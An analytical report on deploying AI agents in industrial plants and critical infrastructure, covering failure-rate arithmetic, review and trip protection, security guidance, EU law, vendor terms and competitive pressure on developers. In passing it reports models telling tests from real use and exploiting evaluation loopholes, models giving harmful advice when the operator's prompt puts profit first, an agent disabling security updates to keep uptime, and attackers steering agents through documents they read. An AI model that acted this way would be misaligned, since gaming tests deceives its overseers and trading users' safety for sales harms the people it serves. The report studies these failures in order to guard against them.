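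In principle, a plant could measure a system's failure rate for itself. If the system passes about 300 realistic tests in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 demands, which is the minimum for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. SIL 3 would take about 3,000 tests. But the calculation holds only if the tests resemble real demands and the system behaves the same way in testing as in operation.

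Language models often violate the second condition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Engineers also usually build some randomness into models, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies. A model can therefore answer a question correctly one day and get the same question wrong the next.

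Updates are also a difficulty because, under change control, a new version of the model counts as a modification, so the 300 tests must start again. OpenAI's Deployment Company promises its clients the newest models immediately, which suits customers who want the latest features, but a plant would do better with a contract that lets it keep an old version for years.

A model can still do ordinary control work if the plant's safety calculations don't depend on it. HSE doesn't let a plant assume that a control system will fail dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system counts as safety equipment. Even that rate is hard to achieve. An agent that acted once an hour and made a mistake 1% of the time would err about every 100 hours, so to meet the limit, at most one in 1,000 of its mistakes could be dangerous.

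### What approval and a trip each add

Even a 1% error rate at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes two steps without error about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). It completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so nearly two in three runs of that length contain at least one mistake.

Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it for the next 50 steps. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Models have improved since then, but even with 99.9% reliability per step, about one in ten 100-step runs would go wrong if the steps were independent.

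Suppose the agent adjusts the process around the pressure vessel in 50 runs a year, each with 100 steps, and makes about 50 mistakes a year. One in 50 of those mistakes would push the pressure past the limit. A reviewer checks every step before it takes effect, and the agent corrects any mistake the reviewer catches.

| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Runs with no mistake left | Dangerous mistakes that reach the vessel | Bursts, with a trip that cuts the risk 150 times |
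|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reviewer) | 37% | one a year | one in 150 years |
| Half | 61% | one in 2 years | one in 300 years |
| Nine in ten | 90% | one in 10 years | one in 1,500 years |

The reviewer reduces the agent's mistakes of all kinds, including the many that would only waste money. The trip doesn't improve the agent's work, but it prevents nearly all the bursts, even without a reviewer. It works the same way whatever mistake the agent made, because it measures only the pressure.

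These gains multiply only if the protections fail independently. If the agent can write to the trip's settings, one bad step could both cause the dangerous pressure and disable the valve. The problem could be harder to see where a model writes code, as Hitachi wants Claude to do for its customers' critical systems. If the same model wrote both the control program and the trip's program, it might misunderstand the process the same way in both.

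HSE warns that failures in ordinary control place more demands on the safety system, so an unreliable agent also weakens the protection behind it. In the first row of the table, the trip has to act once a year, the most its SIL 2 figure allows for. An agent that triggered the trip more often would move it into the stricter category for systems in frequent use, and the plant would have to reassess it.

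Trips also cover only hazards that somebody identified in advance and that a sensor can detect. No trip would catch an error in ADNOC's plan for an oilfield. Stopping is also not always safe, because some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling. A power grid is even harder to protect. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but moves its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. An agent that made several plausible mistakes at once could black out a region even if every protective device worked as intended.

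### Why a person's approval can fail

The bottom row of the table assumes a reviewer who misses one mistake in ten. HSE uses the same figure for how often plant operators typically fail to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate may fall to one in 100. But an alarm alerts these operators to a problem. A person who approves an agent's work gets no such alert and sees mostly correct proposals, so one in ten may well be optimistic.

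HSE advises that a control room should never present more alarms than the operator can act on, and should keep the most urgent ones in view. A plant could apply the same rule to approvals by requiring a signature only on the five steps that could cause harm, rather than on all 100. Someone would have to identify those five in advance, which is harder when an agent can choose its own route to a goal.

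The reviewer also needs a separate source of information. If the agent summarises the sensor readings and bases its proposed action on that summary, the proposal will look sensible to a reviewer who sees only the summary. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. Checking takes time, and the agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

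Relying on AI may also erode the skills staff need to disagree with it. Switching it off and running by hand is already only a short-term option at most sites. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The survey doesn't show that AI caused this.

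### What the security agencies advise

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is the most specific official advice on AI in operational technology. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible falsehoods.

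The agencies map uses of AI onto the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems for a line or a whole site at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models, trained for one task such as spotting a worn bearing, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

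Most of the agencies' practical advice is about keeping that boundary. The plant should push data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. Where AI does change control settings, the plant should add points where a person must intervene and be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Staff should first test a system away from production. The agencies also ask the buyer to consider whether an established technology would do the job.

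According to the advice, a buyer should negotiate a contract that states which AI features a product contains and lets the operator turn them off. The supplier should also disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies admit that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. BP and several security companies contributed to the document, but its acknowledgements list no frontier developer.

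Newer guidance is stricter about agents but less specific about plants. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other agencies and published in May, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is mainly about office IT, although the agencies also address it to critical infrastructure. They want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

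That advice doesn't fit well with what developers are selling. SAP plans agents that reroute orders mid-shipment, and ADNOC's agents will estimate how decisions affect production and sales. Neither use is clearly low-risk, at least financially.

In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the US standards institute NIST would write a fuller document, a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will address the need for deterministic behaviour and for systems that fail safely. *Concept Note*'s examples include robots with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, similar to the combination of agent and trip described above.

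Attackers are another reason to keep the boundary. CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, including some intrusions at critical infrastructure organisations. These attackers brought their own agents, but an agent with access to plant equipment would give attackers a new target, and they could try to steer it through a document it reads.

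### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. For critical infrastructure, the class covers AI intended as a safety component in running important digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, and one of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Oil production isn't on the list, and an agent that orders spare parts for a water company would normally fall outside the definition of a safety component.

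Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure, the supplier can usually carry out the conformity assessment itself. The Act does not set maximum failure rates, whereas IEC 61508 does.

If a utility or a consultancy gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, the Act treats that company as the supplier, so these duties may fall on it rather than on the frontier developer. For example, a consultancy that connected Claude to a pressure alarm could take on most of the obligations, although Anthropic builds the model.

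The EU's AI rules for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers will now apply from 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, older industrial safety laws still cover European plants, but AI-specific duties depend on what buyers and sellers agree.

### What the developers' terms allow, and who pays

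OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take different positions on infrastructure in their published terms. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Its 2023 policy was stricter and banned any use of its models to manage or operate energy, transport or water infrastructure. The change opened a market to OpenAI, but models had also improved by then, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered.

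Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids using Claude to disrupt or destroy power grids, water plants and similar systems. It requires human review for certain consumer-facing uses, such as legal and medical advice, but not for running infrastructure. A utility that uses Claude in its operations has to decide for itself how much human review to require.

Google's standard cloud terms have the strictest wording. They forbid uses, such as in nuclear facilities or air traffic control, where a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Read literally, they would bar customers from giving Gemini direct control of most hazardous equipment. But a large customer may negotiate different terms, and enforcement depends on whether Google can see what the customer is doing.

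The three companies' standard terms generally cap the developer's liability at about the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost production. If a refinery pays $10 million a year for a model and a bad recommendation leads to $500 million of damage, the refinery and its insurers would bear about $490 million, even if the developer were at fault. A negotiated contract could divide the loss differently.

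People outside the contract have other rights. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker without proving negligence, and the maker can't remove that right by contract. The claim may extend to the developer of a defective component. The rules don't compensate a company for its own losses, so the refinery couldn't claim under them.

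### When the customer tells the model to put money first

A customer also influences safety through the instructions it writes for the model. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested what happens when those instructions put sales ahead of the user's safety. They wrote 32 situations in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, such as a diabetic asking about a sugary supplement. In each one, the products with the highest profit margins could do the user the most harm.

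The researchers ran every situation at five levels of pressure, making 160 scenarios. The instructions were neutral at the lowest level, and at the highest they made revenue the only measure and directed the model to leave out any warning that might delay a purchase. One AI model played the user, one of eight others played the assistant, and a judge model scored the assistant from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

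With neutral instructions, the average score was 1.08. Harmful compliance rose by 504% at the highest level, where the models differed widely:

| Model | Catastrophic failures under extreme pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

Grok told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini recommended a cleaning product after noting in its reasoning that the mixture was potentially lethal. No model became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew from minor to critical, and five became significantly less careful.

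The ranking needs some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 both came first and judged the conversations. The researchers checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini score 450 related conversations, and both also rated Claude models higher, by similar margins. Human scores on 100 conversations agreed closely with the judge's. The exact percentages are less certain. With 32 situations at the highest pressure, one failure would be about 3%, so GPT-5.2's 2% implies repeated runs that the paper doesn't explain. The paper also gives the number of catastrophic conversations as over 350 in one place and 500 in another. Mistral's model gave one of the worst responses under neutral instructions, so commercial pressure didn't cause every failure.

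The results don't show how often models would fail in industry. The models in the study were persuading strangers to buy things, whereas a refinery engineer has training, colleagues and her own instruments, backed by an automatic shutdown that persuasion can't affect. The study also didn't test the effect of competition between developers, since the pressure came from the business using the model.

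Similar pressure could still arise in a plant, though. A plant manager is unlikely to write that revenue is the only measure, but might well ask an agent to maximise output and avoid unplanned stoppages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example from office IT, in which an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates because they require a restart. Before installation, the plant could easily run its own version of the experiment by giving the agent the manager's instruction and readings from a failing bearing, then checking whether it still recommends stopping the pump.

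## Why would competition make a developer less careful, and when would it make one more careful?

Competition can discourage caution because a developer that tests a model for three more months may lose a contract to a rival that doesn't. But it can also encourage caution, because a refinery that has had an accident with one company's model is unlikely to buy that company's next one. Almost all the evidence on which pressure is stronger concerns rivalry in general, and neither the mathematical models nor the experiment described below includes an industrial customer.

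### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the argument that rivalry makes developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

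A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's win, so the team values a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other, if they would lose most of the market when a rival wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. Once it has picked a safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

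- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The runner-up has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.

The runner-up stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 if enmity is 1. The leader takes these risks because the runner-up is willing to gamble, even if the leader would prefer to be careful.

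To work out the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from a range. If that range is as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

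In these cases, adding teams increases the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. A wider range of capabilities reduces the danger, because skipping precautions would rarely change which team wins. If the range were three times as wide, the 67% danger for two teams with an enmity of 1 would fall to 30%.

The danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for AI developers, who publish test scores for their systems. The teams in the model learn only about each other's capabilities, not their precautions, so the result doesn't support keeping safety tests secret.

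### Where the race model doesn't fit a company with customers

The race happens once and has one winner, whereas AI developers compete for one contract after another. The a16z survey found that most large companies use several model families, so a developer that loses one project can still win the next. That should keep enmity well below 1, unless developers believe an early lead will become permanent.

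Precautions also never help a team win, because the race has no buyers. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider buyers who value safety, but the same derivation can include them. Suppose buyers reward precautions enough that each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by only half a unit. The runner-up would then have to reduce its safety by 0.4 to close a lead of 0.2, and the leader's safety level at an enmity of 1 would double from 0.2 to 0.4. If each unit of safety lowered the score by a fifth of a unit, the leader could be completely safe. If the reward exceeded the score lost to precautions, being safe would not conflict with winning.

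Another unrealistic assumption is that a disaster in the race wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain, which makes the race look safer than the real market. An industrial accident may cost a developer far less, because its standard terms cap its liability. A developer could therefore find it profitable to take risks that a team in the race would refuse.

### When developers share the danger

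Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons developers move too fast. Each wants to reach the commercial prize first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's economic model, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

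Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap between those two chances of catastrophe. The share depends on which cause is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65%, or 44% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages are less precise than they look, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research on more capable models, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. Impatience and shared danger could explain only a small part of it, so the contest had to account for the rest. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

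The calculation also can't test whether customers encourage caution. Customers receive whatever computing power is left over, but their purchases don't affect what a developer gains from winning. Spending on safety is also fixed, so the developers in Gan's calculation choose only how fast to go.

### What people did in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each acted as a company competing against one other participant.

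In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

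Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that participants would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. In the 90% group, two players could expect about 7 points each if both always chose Unsafe and 59 each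 if both always chose Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so their remaining results are exploratory. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65–70% of the time. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

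The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another, where the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). A simpler analysis weakly suggested the opposite, with participants who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. In the full analyses, the estimates also reverse for participants who had just chosen Unsafe. At most, falling behind seems to make people who have been playing safe more likely to choose Unsafe.

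The experiment can't show that competition causes carelessness, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. The unsafe choice also paid more in each round, regardless of the final prize. The participants had no customers to lose and couldn't hurt bystanders. The copying seems the result most likely to carry over to companies, since developers watch each other's releases closely. But a developer decides over months, with lawyers and engineers involved, while these participants had two minutes per choice and a few pounds at stake.

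### Why an industrial customer might reward caution

A factory that gets bad maintenance advice from a model loses production, so testing before release makes the product more useful as well as safer. Large industrial companies are also demanding buyers, with engineers who can run their own trials and lawyers who can write conditions into a contract. Losing even one of the largest of these companies would hurt a developer such as Anthropic, which depends heavily on a few big customers.

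A reputation for safety may also win business, which is presumably why Hitachi highlighted Anthropic's reputation when announcing their partnership. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, acknowledges that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change its effect.

The threat of losing customers can be a strong incentive. Suppose a customer would pay $10 million a year for five years. Rushing the release lets the developer start earning three months sooner but makes a serious accident more likely. The table, which includes only revenue, shows how much added risk the developer could accept before rushing lowered its expected revenue.

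| What delay costs | What an accident costs | Rushing pays if it adds less risk than |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' fees ($2.5 million) | This customer ($50 million) | 5% |
| Three months' fees ($2.5 million) | This customer and nine like it ($500 million) | 0.5% |
| The whole contract, because a rival takes it ($50 million) | This customer and nine like it ($500 million) | 10% |

In the middle row, reputation makes the developer very careful, because an accident at one site would frighten nine other customers. In the bottom row, the same ten customers are at stake, but a rival is ready to take the new contract, and the developer would accept 20 times as much added risk. The same company could therefore be careful with existing customers and careless when bidding for a new one. The cost of a real delay also depends on investors and on spending that continues during the delay.

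### Which dangers a buyer can see

Customers can punish a developer for carelessness only if they notice the harm and trace it to the model, and they have little reason to punish the developer unless they are harmed themselves. The last column of this table is an inference from the other two.

| Danger | Can a customer see it before buying? | Who suffers | Likely effect of customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
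| Frequent errors or interruptions | Yes, in a trial | The customer | Strong |
| A rare but dangerous error in a plant | Only with hundreds or thousands of realistic tests | The customer, its staff and its neighbours | Moderate |
| One flaw that affects many companies at once | Hardly | Several industries and the people they serve | Weak |
| Criminals using the model for cyberattacks or weapons | Only if the developer discloses its tests | Mostly strangers | Very weak |

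Even a trial can mislead a buyer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A buyer who compared only the scores would have missed the problem and might have preferred the friendlier model.

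Developers know more than buyers do about what went wrong during training and testing, and they keep much of it to themselves. They have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or security. But it also means a developer can save money by skimping on a precaution without its customers finding out, and then a careful rival gets no reward for taking it.

Harm to third parties is harder for the market to correct because better information wouldn't be enough. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a market failure, in which the developer doesn't bear the full cost to society. Their example is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the harm. An industrial example would be a chemical company that uses a model for maintenance while criminals use the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Extra testing against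 such attacks would delay the company's next upgrade and bring it little benefit. The company might even prefer a developer with weaker filters if strict ones kept blocking its chemists' legitimate questions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they surveyed AI specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers as moderately vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation rather than to the harm itself. But they assigned the main responsibility for preventing harm to the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

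The law can make companies pay for some of the harm their AI systems cause. If a water company's AI system harms the people who drink the water, they can sue, which gives the company a reason to demand a safer model. This works best when the victims can identify the cause. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is difficult to trace an AI-related harm to a design choice, partly because developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

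### How much buyers would give up for safety

A survey of purchasing managers could measure how much buyers value caution if it asked how many months their companies had waited, or how much more they had paid, for a better-tested model. Asking whether safety is important would be less useful, because almost any manager could say yes without giving anything up. The a16z survey's figures on suppliers and switching costs don't measure these trade-offs, so they can't show whether safety wins contracts.

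Saeri and colleagues compare AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is also the most exposed to failures, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and society's low tolerance for accidents give the people responsible reasons to act. Saeri and colleagues call such mechanisms "nascent or absent" for AI. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of law from the effect of customers, so it doesn't show how safe aircraft would be if airlines' demands were the only pressure on manufacturers.

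The example of industrial safety equipment suggests that standards can make customer demand for safety more effective. A plant can ask for an automatic shutdown system that meets safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), and suppliers can then compete on price while still meeting that requirement. No comparable rating exists for language models. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

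*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, as a warning, arguing that healthy competition failed to stop the spread of addictive content that harms users and society. Advertisers provide much of the money but don't suffer most of the harm, so the example fits the idea that markets protect paying customers best. It is weaker evidence that competition wouldn't protect factory owners, who lose money when a model fails.

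### What experts say about competition

Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. A developer that delays a release for more testing, for example, risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues explain why this pressure might exist but do not estimate its size. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited.

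*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows more explicitly that competition could make developers more careful, since they may profit from safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulation. But it argues that fierce competition is likely to distort how they weigh the costs and benefits, and recommends that they cooperate on safety research.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 AI risks, over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The specialists rated the severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave competition a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm by 2030,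 such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at about 7% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective measures, one of the largest drops on the list.

The survey's definition of competition limits what we can conclude from these numbers. It covered races between states as well as companies, and described competition as raising the risk of unsafe releases. The experts therefore rated how bad that danger was and didn't weigh it against any benefits of competition. They also rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition wasn't among the five most common choices.

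The survey provides little information about industrial customers. The experts rated agriculture and manufacturing among the less vulnerable sectors, and Saeri and colleagues link this rating to those sectors' lower use of AI. Manufacturers have since signed agreements that could change that assessment.

### Where the two accounts disagree

We would expect developers to relax their precautions as rivals advance if rivalry mainly makes them careless, and to take the most care where customers can see and punish lapses if customer demand mainly makes them careful.

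| What happens | Expected result if the race dominates | Expected result if customer demand dominates |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival releases a stronger model | The developer shortens its tests or loosens its promises | The developer changes little |
| A developer gains a large lead | It becomes more careful | It changes little |
| A model causes an accident at a customer's site | Customers keep buying the most capable model | The developer loses contracts and its rivals improve their safeguards |
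| Industrial customers supply more of a developer's revenue | Its precautions don't improve | It improves reliability, logs and controls |
| Testing would protect only strangers | The developer cuts it when a rival is close | The developer gives it less attention, whether or not a rival is close |

Competition could make a developer more careful in some ways and less careful in others. The developer might give factories better controls over what an agent can do and, in the same month, weaken a promise about biological weapons. That would suggest customers can make a developer more careful, but only about dangers that affect them.

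Some events fit more than one account. If one developer adds a safeguard and another copies it, the second may be trying to keep its customers, or it may have more room to be careful now that its rival has slowed down. Timing can also mislead. A developer that loosens a promise a week after a rival's release may be reacting to the rival, or it may have found the promise unworkable. Internal documents from before the release would be better evidence than the date.

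## Do investors and fixed costs make it harder to delay a model?

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This makes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a useful source on what might stop the company from delaying a model. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The figures suggest that Anthropic could easily afford a short delay, but that repeated delays would conflict with the growth it has committed to fund. The figures cover all customers, so they are evidence about competition in general, not specifically about competition for industrial and enterprise customers.

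### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, as Sharma explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). This approach lets Anthropic respond to unforeseen dangers, but it also makes it easier for commercial pressure to influence the decision.

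Anthropic warns shareholders that its caution may cost them money, a warning broad enough to cover a delayed model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company's public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts the shares in the near term. A draft that Reuters saw extended the warning beyond the near term, to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

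Other passages show why the company might hesitate to delay a model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that many of its competitors for computing power have far more money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the core plan is to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. A long pause would put that plan at risk.

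Developers can also lose business by restricting what customers may do. Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is contesting in court. Other customers might now delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to the risk factors that Nolan summarises in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

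A careless rival could also hurt Anthropic. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic says a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" even if Claude played no part. Anthropic can't prevent a rival's incident by delaying its own models. This may help explain why, on Mowshowitz's reading, it will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do but will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does.

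On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", and the message that Hindustan Times quotes contains no condition about rivals. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic will hold back any particular model it considers unsafe, but they conflict if he meant that it will slow its research in general.

### Why fixed computing costs make lost sales more expensive

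Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and many can leave at any time, but its contracts with suppliers are much firmer. As of 30 September 2026, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports another $150–175 billion of possible payments under contracts that don't fix an amount.

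Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a direct competitor and one of its largest suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, probably from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. When Anthropic's known commitments stood at $518 billion, Reuters calculated that for about 80% of them, the company either couldn't cancel or had to pay even if it didn't use the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.

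Fixed computing contracts make a lost sale more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. If it had rented all of this by the hour and needed it in proportion to sales, losing $100 of sales would have saved it about $55 and left it about $45 worse off, ignoring other costs. If it had already committed to pay for the computing, it would have saved nothing and been $100 worse off.

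Anthropic could still use the chips during a delay, either to test the delayed model or to train the next one, which would recover some of the loss. It has room to do more testing, since safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear.

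### What a 30-day delay might cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion as filed, or about $184 million a day. Delaying a new model wouldn't stop this revenue, because customers could keep using the old ones. Anthropic would lose only revenue from the extra work the new model would have attracted and from customers who left for a rival.

If this comes to 10% of sales, the delay would cost Anthropic about $550 million, since its sales over 30 days would normally be about $5.5 billion. The 10% is invented for illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero or much higher.

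| Compared with | Amount | Size of a $550 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter operating loss | $567 million | Nearly as large |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | 0.8%, or about three days of payments |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September | $131.8 billion | 0.4% |

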